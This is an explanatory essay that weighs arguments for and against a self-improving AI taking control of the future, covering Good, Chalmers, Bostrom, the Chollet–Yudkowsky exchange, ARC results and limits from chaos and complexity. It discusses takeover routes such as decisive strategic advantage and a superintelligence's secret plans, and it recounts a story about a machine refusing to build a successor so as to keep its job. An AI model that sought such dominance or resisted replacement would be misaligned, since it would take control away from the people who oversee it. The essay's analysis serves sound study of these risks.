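# Why some thinkers doubt that a self-improving AI would come to shape the world

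## How self-improvement is supposed to give an AI control of the future

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. The term still applies if people do part of the work. Many who expect an explosion think it would end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. They also think that the goals of this AI, or of whoever directed it, would largely determine what happens to the world from then on.

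Proponents believe that a self-improving AI would quickly become the main force shaping the world, and sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some think AI research gets harder too fast for self-improvement to continue. Others accept that it could produce a superintelligence but question whether that superintelligence could do much in the physical world. To sort these objections, we first need to state the argument in the strongest form its defenders have given it.

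### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

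Later writers mostly quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often stop before that condition, although it is the only part of the passage that deals with control.

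The definition starts from a machine already far above human level, so the argument also has to explain how AI gets there from human level. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one by spending twice as much. Good gave no calculation for this, and also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

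The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as explicit premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three are qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something, such as a war or a decision to stop, that keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities.

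Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to get geniuses. By contrast, designers can improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer. The step from AI+ to AI++ then works by induction. A machine more intelligent than its maker can make a machine more intelligent than any its maker could have made, and that machine can do the same. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

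Whether an explosion occurs depends heavily on that thesis. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, on some agreed scale, the forty-ninth generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. The first case is an explosion, while the second shows diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields less progress than the one before.

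Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how fast the climb would go, and answers with a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

In Bostrom's equation, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power, the effort applied to making it more intelligent, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to hold steady or fall once AI reaches human level. A project could buy more hardware, a machine that reads well could absorb the whole internet, and one missing insight might be found when everything else was ready. He expects effort to rise, at first because success attracts money and later because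 the AI itself contributes. He calls the point beyond which the system's own actions mainly drive its improvement the "crossover". From there, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

Bostrom defines a takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one. Most of the dispute concerns fast takeoff in a looser sense, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days to about a year, too quickly for society to adjust.

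Grace does not think the argument holds as it stands, and places its most controversial step before the crossover. Many tools already help their makers a little. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. An AI project has to supply a large share of its own inputs before the loop matters, and Bostrom's chapter gives no measure of how far away that point is.

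### Five separate claims

The route from a self-improving AI to control of the future runs through five claims:

1. AI can take over AI research.
2. The resulting loop speeds up rather than fades.
3. There is much room above human intelligence.
4. Intelligence turns quickly into physical and social power.
5. One system or group gets far ahead of all the others.

Good's famous passage covers the beginning of this list but very little of the end. A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still depend on them for its electricity.

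The case for letting AI take over AI research is that research is intellectual work, and AI is getting better at intellectual work. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) dates the start of an intelligence explosion to when a sufficiently qualified machine begins work at an AI laboratory. A machine that could only run a household would not be enough, because progress would still be limited by the speed and depth of human thought. Critics object that some part of research will still need people, and that this part will be a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits the whole process however much the other parts improve.

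Proponents also need the loop to speed up, and it is easy to confuse this with a weaker claim. In a comment on lukeprog's (2011) post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, antigonus put the difference in symbols. Let f(x, y) be the time a designer with an IQ of x needs to build a machine with an IQ of y. More intelligent designers surely reach any fixed target sooner, so f falls as x rises and y stays fixed. An explosion requires f(x, x+1) to fall as x rises, even though the target rises too. A machine with an IQ of 180 may be much better than a human at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to build it than humans took to build the first machine.

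Chalmers argues that modest differences in ability bring large differences in results, citing as evidence that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. Antigonus replies that the computer was far less intelligent than an average person, so the example leaves open whether designers can keep designing things more intelligent than themselves. This reply seems right, but it doesn't affect Chalmers's other argument, that machines can also become faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave the classic version in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on the new computers do the research, the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, but a small gain in intelligence together with a large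 gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Critics argue that the accelerating loop could be limited by diminishing returns or by a shortage of something other than thought, most often computer chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better software alone might advance AI a long way on existing chips. Economists use growth equations to study the question.

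The claim that intelligence can exceed the human level has good general support. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adds that present computers are nowhere near the physical limits on computation. One objection is that some problems are unsolvable or unpredictable for any intelligence. Another is that "intelligence" is not a single quantity that can increase without end. Chalmers partly answers the second objection by arguing that self-improvement needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at programming.

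If an AI's programming skill explodes, its other abilities rise only as far as they correlate with that skill. Chalmers's list of those other abilities includes waging war, making peace and taking over the world, so it is harder to show that the AI would gain control of the future. Hutter distinguishes two kinds of explosion, inward and outward, that both produce superintelligence. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, and people outside watch something they cannot follow but which need not harm them. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers, and people have to compete for resources with a superior rival. Critics who doubt that intelligence would quickly bring power point to the time that experiments and factories take, and to the freedom of people and institutions to ignore good advice.

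Finally, one system or group has to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The best reason to expect such a lead is the speed of self-improvement. Loosemore compares an AI that doubles its intelligence in two months with one that takes five years. If a rival is six months behind, the leader is eight times as intelligent at the faster rate but only about 7% more intelligent at the slower one. Sceptics object that ideas leak, that competitors work on the same problems, and that a single project would have to match the output of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson has made that last objection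 to Bostrom.

People can and do reject one of these claims while accepting the others. Loosemore thinks an explosion is probable but finds it implausible that a lone inventor could outpace larger teams or that a team could keep its work secret. In his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo presents the view that a decisive lead does not require a sudden explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, separately estimates the initial boost from automating research, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software.

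It would still be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the claims together, because the claims are not independent. A faster loop makes a decisive lead more likely, as the figures for the six-month gap show, and more room for improvement gives the loop longer to run. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance and ignored these links would arrive at 33% for the whole. The conclusion can also sometimes hold even if one claim is false, since an AI might gain power slowly.

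The list also leaves out the possibility that someone stops the process. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle to an explosion, and Hutter agrees but thinks it not very likely. The machine itself could also be unwilling. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

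### Doubts about possibility, speed and outcome

Whichever of the five claims they dispute, sceptics differ in how much they mean to deny. The most sweeping doubt is whether AI can equal humans at all, and Chalmers discusses its best-known defenders. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computing machine can do everything the human mind does. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers can set Searle and Block aside here, because a system whose outputs are superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

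Most serious sceptics in 2026 doubt the predicted speed of self-improvement, its predicted outcome, or both. They do not deny that AI can equal humans.

People who doubt the speed accept that AI will pass human ability, perhaps by a wide margin, but expect this to take decades, giving governments and companies time to respond. Some proponents hardly count this as disagreement. Loosemore would still call a climb to a thousand times human intelligence an explosion "of sorts" if it took a century. But the difference in speed is large for anyone living through it, and it also separates a fast takeoff from ordinary, if rapid, technological change.

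To doubt the outcome is to doubt that any AI will end up in charge, however capable it becomes. People might keep control through law and ownership, or power might stay spread among many AIs and institutions. Showing that AI will improve slowly does not show that no AI will end up in charge. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter under lukeprog's post, thought that human values could gradually lose their influence over the future as people modify their own minds, and that this loss could be as irrevocable as one caused by an intelligence explosion. So evidence that drug trials or chip factories take years is much stronger evidence against a fast takeoff than against an eventual loss of human control.

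## François Chollet's argument that intelligence cannot explode

In November 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion will not happen. It circulated as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, though Chollet's website gives the title as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line the following month in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

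Chollet accepts that civilisation may eventually build machines more intelligent than any one person. He denies that such a machine could build one more intelligent than itself, any more than one person can today. He gives four main reasons: every intelligence fits a particular body, culture and set of problems; people with exceptional IQs rarely gain exceptional power; most human ability lies in tools and institutions; and science advances steadily even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky asks only whether these reasons support the conclusion, and doesn't try to prove that an explosion will occur.

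### A body, a culture and a set of problems

Chollet holds that general intelligence does not exist and that every intelligence is specialized for a particular way of life, such as an octopus's or a human's. In support, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replies that almost all of those possible problems come from worlds without any patterns, and that people don't live in one. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to the eighteenth century, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

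*(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)*

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a chance of 1 in 6. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating head, tail, tail, where Laplace's rule would go on giving heads a chance of about one in three. None of these methods beats chance on a fair coin. But in a world with patterns, some methods work in far more situations than others, and "general" doesn't have to mean more than that here, so Yudkowsky is clearly right on this point.

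Chollet next argues that a mind depends on its body and upbringing. A human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up outside human society never acquire language. He concludes that improving a brain alone would help no more than speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky answers that people have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, and could probably learn to steer a robot octopus from a console. He says that adults were always present as human children evolved, so natural selection never had to favour an ability to develop without them. He also objects that Chollet goes from "a mind needs some experience" to "a mind needs so much experience that progress is slow" without arguing for the second claim.

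He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human play after three days of practice against itself. This example is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in those three days, which was possible because a game of Go takes a computer very little time. When experience is slow or expensive to get, a learner has to manage with little of it, and the AI of 2017 was very bad at that. Chollet was right that experience is necessary, but neither of them could say how much a better mind would need.

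### Exceptional people and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if the brain mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. He adds that someone of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing, one small language and few challenges. On this view, people's surroundings limit what they achieve, and their brains have capacity to spare.

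The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Those examples answer the part of Chollet's argument about unsolvable problems, but not the part about taking over the world. Yudkowsky's own answer is better. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and it is unlikely to have contained much machinery that other brains lack. If a mental ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each one, all ten come together in about one person in a thousand, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to a whole species. Even the most gifted people are small variations on one design, so comparing them with other people reveals little about minds outside the human range.

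He then applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, so by the same logic no human should be able to reach the Moon. Several of Chollet's other points fail this test too. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and their environment, and a brain with better parts is presumably harder to coordinate, but humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees.

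Yudkowsky is right about the inference, because we can learn almost nothing about a system that thinks a thousand times faster than anyone from the record of people with high IQs. That record is evidence about what some extra intelligence does for one human among others, and even there the power a person gains over other people depends on much besides intelligence.

But the chimpanzee comparison doesn't prove the whole case either. People with essentially modern brains lived for more than 100,000 years without rockets, and the knowledge that later generations built up separates an astronaut from a chimpanzee at least as much as the brain does. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that chimpanzees accumulate almost no knowledge however long they have, so the better brain must have made the accumulation possible. Even so, people had that brain for a very long time before they built rockets, and no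 chimpanzee designed it. The comparison is good evidence that intelligence can rise far above a given level, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine could get there by redesigning itself.

### Tools, institutions and the pace of science

Chollet's third reason is that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No individual could build an AI from nothing, but billions of people working over thousands of years can. A future AI would be one more contributor to this work. Chollet says brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

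Yudkowsky finds this last claim startling. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, the field would move perhaps 50 times as fast. The researchers would then lose 95% of the extra speed to waiting, so he largely agrees with Chollet about bottlenecks. But they disagree about whether the remaining speedup is large. At 50 times the normal rate, a decade of progress would take about ten weeks, which would easily count as a fast takeoff.

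He also attacks the assumption that a single mind cannot get much further than civilisation has. The assumption is false for Go and for chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Garry Kasparov also won a game of chess against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so adding more brains to a problem can be a very inefficient way to solve it. These examples refute the assumption as a general rule, but they are weak evidence about AI research. A chess program is given the rules in advance and can easily check who has won, while a researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works.

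Mathematics is a fairer test, since checking a proof needs no laboratory. Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. In September 2026, users in kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra*, on the forum Hacker News, compared two results on the spacing of prime numbers. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had just proved that gaps of at most 240 occur infinitely often, improving on the previous bound of 246. Days later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had lowered the bound to 186, a step nine times as large. The model's paper cites Stadlmann's earlier work, so Chollet can still say that civilisation supplied the tools, but it is much harder to maintain that human brains were not limiting progress.

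Chollet's fourth and last reason is that some other part of a self-improving system always becomes a bottleneck. He points out that such systems are everywhere. Robots make better robots, empires conquer the means to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, yet he says none of these explodes. His main example is science, where physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950 despite a huge increase in effort, partly because training takes longer and researchers know ever narrower fields. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but repeats that bottlenecks typically stop it from exploding. He compares a self-improving system to a device that meets friction from the surrounding air, and gives communication between researchers as an example of friction in science.

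Chollet had said that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has. Chollet's own example of investing also counts against his claim, because money at compound interest grows exponentially. Neither case is an explosion, however. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, and that growth requires more workers and machines.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem, but offers no evidence for either claim. His argument about education is more convincing. Every new scientist has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas an AI that has learned it can be copied. Copying would remove one of the obstacles Chollet describes but leave others. The most important is that discoveries get harder as a field advances,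 an effect economists have measured.

This part of the essay has held up best. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar case without relying on Chollet's claims about IQ or general intelligence. It accepts that AI models will become central to AI development and expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But it predicts that friction at each step will make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

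### The ARC puzzles

Experiments can investigate how much experience a machine needs to learn something new, and Chollet went on to design some. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that the field needed a definition of intelligence that allowed fair comparisons between machines and people. That year he also released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test learning rather than stored knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

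In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models grew enormously without getting much better at these puzzles, and The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reports that the large model GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%. The best models now score 98.5%. In a post collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet calls ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Failing it showed an almost total lack of that ability, while passing showed only that a system had some.

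ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder, though each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that April. A commenter under the EA Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* said that failing the test ruled out AGI but passing would not prove it. By December the best commercial model had reached 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). The organisers suspected that AI companies were raising their scores by guessing the puzzles in advance. A Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* calls this "preemptive brute forcing", and Chollet expected it to happen again with the third version, at greater expense. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

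Unlike the earlier grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, recalls that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, with the best at 0.50%. Doing well on the grid puzzles does not guarantee doing well on the games. One DeepSeek model from October 2026 scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

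In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From one turn to the next, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar difference in September, Constantin (2026) credited the score to the harness, the software around the model, in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

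That headline goes too far. On kibae's thread, an OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders said the adapted setup uses the default settings of OpenAI's products, which nobody had tuned for the test. The employee expected the older GPT-5.6 Sol to score about 30% with that setup, compared with 7.8% on the standard one. If so, better memory explains some of the gain, and a better model explains most of the rest.

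The number of moves matters more for the dispute with Yudkowsky, because it measures how much experience the model needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than that person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. AlphaGo Zero had needed millions of games to master Go, but nine years later a model could learn an unfamiliar game from fewer moves than an ordinary person.

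GPT-6 Astra also built tools in a separate setup that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Chollet had argued that human ability depends on external tools. Yudkowsky had asked why that should slow down an AI that can make its own, and in these small games it did not slow GPT-6 Astra down.

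The scores undermine two parts of the essay. Chollet wrote in 2017 that all known intelligent systems were highly specialised, but that description is hard to apply to a language model that also learns strange games efficiently. He also imagined people developing superhuman AI "collectively over centuries", and that timescale now looks far too long.

They are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence can explode. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and does not call the model AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks. More importantly, a model could be excellent at learning games while its help with designing better AI soon ran into diminishing returns.

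Models scored much lower on a benchmark aimed directly at AI research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model's architecture. Each task starts from a working solution, and the score is the share of the distance from there to a perfect result that the AI covers. For example, if the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the AI reaches 74%, it scores 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Since a perfect result may be unattainable, the scores measure how much room is left, not how the models compare with human researchers.

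### What Chollet says now

Chollet now thinks AI is advancing faster than he had expected. In a comment quoted on kibae's thread, he recalls that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, he predicted a leading model would master it in about a year. It took about six months, and he thinks "the speed of progress will surprise a lot of people". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also expects AGI sooner than he did before.

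None of this means that Chollet has withdrawn his argument against an explosion. His website still lists the essay, with a summary that attributes the idea of an explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence. In a more recent post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He says that making a system more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher, since a ball that is already nearly round can improve only a little.

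This is a better argument than the one from high IQs, because it gives a reason for a limit instead of inferring one from existing people. A learner cannot extract more from an observation than the observation contains. But Chollet would also have to show that people are already close to the limit, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that ordinary people are not, at least in simple games. The limit would also apply only to what a mind learns from each piece of experience, not to how fast the mind runs or how many copies of it work at once.

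## What no intelligence could predict or compute

While Chollet's limit concerns what a mind can learn from each observation, other writers have looked for limits in physics and mathematics. A proved limit holds for every possible mind, human or not. But a limit can lie so far above human ability that an AI would surpass people long before reaching it.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes, even if the system follows exact and simple rules. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, works through the example of a ball bouncing between three round bumpers at the top of a pinball table. To keep the calculation simple, the table is flat and frictionless, and the player just tries to keep the ball among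 the bumpers for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards a bumper of radius R. Because the bumper is round, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. Over the distance L to the next bumper, the gap between them grows to at least 2L/R times what it was. With a radius of 2 cm and 5 cm between bumpers, that factor is 5, and so

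*error after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error*

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. An error of that size in the ball's starting position grows to less than half a centimetre after eleven bounces and to 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so if two balls started an atom's width apart and one hit the next bumper in the middle, the other would miss it. Aiming more finely than an atom's width doesn't help. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the error from the velocity then grows with each bounce.

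In a chaotic system, better instruments improve prediction very little. If a player aims to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error passes a centimetre on the third bounce. A machine a million times as precise can predict only four times as far ahead. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it on the flippers and sending it up high-scoring ramps that return it. A commenter on the copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* posted to the forum LessWrong replies that control usually looks like this. Another commenter, on the forum's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, adds that an AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting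 things that can't be predicted.

The arithmetic supports the commenters. A machine that could correct the ball's path after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce ahead. To keep the error under a centimetre, it would have to place the ball to within about two millimetres each time, which is far coarser than atomic precision. Averages are often predictable too. Next July will be warmer in Europe than January, even though nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular day that month.

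To steer a chaotic system, a machine must be able to observe and push it faster than the errors grow. Opponents can also add chaos on purpose. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers did this to make the game unpredictable again. A superintelligence's secret plan could fail as easily as anyone else's if it relied on a long chain of exact events, but it might not if it left room for frequent corrections.

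### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind can learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in code, sending one bit a second for a month and a half. The message is a picture, and another follows ten years later. With a decade to study each one, scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think so slowly that only three days have passed for them when humanity takes over their world.

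Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not yet favour that theory over others, but it would be considering it. He accepts that one new bit can on average eliminate no more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty well-chosen bits could reduce a million equally likely theories to one, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

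titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits are useless. The twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty, and a 400-megapixel camera records nothing of interest with its lens cap on. Yudkowsky's own account of the limit allows for this, since it includes the rule that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated.

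The main obstacle is what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where the same data fit several theories equally well and further thought cannot show which is right. Three video frames might show an apple accelerating downwards. Newton's explanation is that a huge mass below attracts it. But the camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could speed up when nothing stops them. Newton's theory also requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a mind that preferred simple explanations would rank it low.

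A longer video wouldn't help much either. Under Newton's law gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but over a metre's fall it changes by only about three parts in ten million. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts, to measure an attraction that small. The evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's is even harder to detect, and includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also admits to a trick. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and the software that made them included neither theory of gravity, so any mind that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

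Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence would think Newton's theory very likely and Einstein's fairly likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would consider Einstein's. Yudkowsky could well be right about that weaker claim. The accelerating spaceship, which titotal offers as a rival explanation, is close to the idea that led Einstein to general relativity, which is that if everything falls at the same rate, gravity is very hard to tell from acceleration. A superintelligence might reason the same way from the same evidence. It would then have the right equations on a long list of candidates, but no way of knowing which ones were right.

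titotal readily concedes that no real AI would be so short of data, and that an AI could reach the same conclusions as people "way, way faster" from the same evidence. A real system would begin with everything physicists have published. Underdetermination would trouble it mainly at the edge of current knowledge, where existing data leave several theories standing and an AI would need new experiments as much as people do.

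### Problems that take too long to solve

The third kind of limit is mathematical. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in intelligence would follow. One of his six arguments is that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity", the amount of computation a problem requires. Some problems cannot be solved by any computer. Turing proved, for example, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running.

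Many more problems can be solved in principle but take far too long. Each city added to a list, for example, roughly doubles the work of finding the shortest route that visits them all, even with the best exact methods. A computer a thousand times as powerful can therefore handle only about ten more cities in the same time, and one a million times as powerful only about twenty more. If computers improve exponentially, the size of such problems they can solve still grows by only a fixed amount each year.

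Walsh concedes that complexity theory mostly describes the worst cases, while AI mostly uses heuristics, rules of thumb that tend to work in practice. But he thinks heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence would do badly on some problems.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made similar arguments in 2015, but *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) finds them weaker than they look. Undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The limits may also be so distant that an intelligence explosion would look the same to us with or without them. These are good answers, but his hope that quantum computers or more exotic machines would escape the limits altogether is much weaker, because no known quantum method makes the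 hardest of these search problems easy, and nobody has shown how to build the exotic machines.

Neither of them says much about which problems are truly hard, and for most of the important ones nobody knew whether they were. In the same month as Walsh's paper, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that his field lacked the tools to prove strong limits and had to rely on assumptions. He was not completely confident in the strongest assumptions, but he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon.

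### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of those assumptions was a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) introduces satisfiability as the question of whether some choice of true or false values for an expression's variables makes the whole expression true. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three variables, and the values have to meet every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

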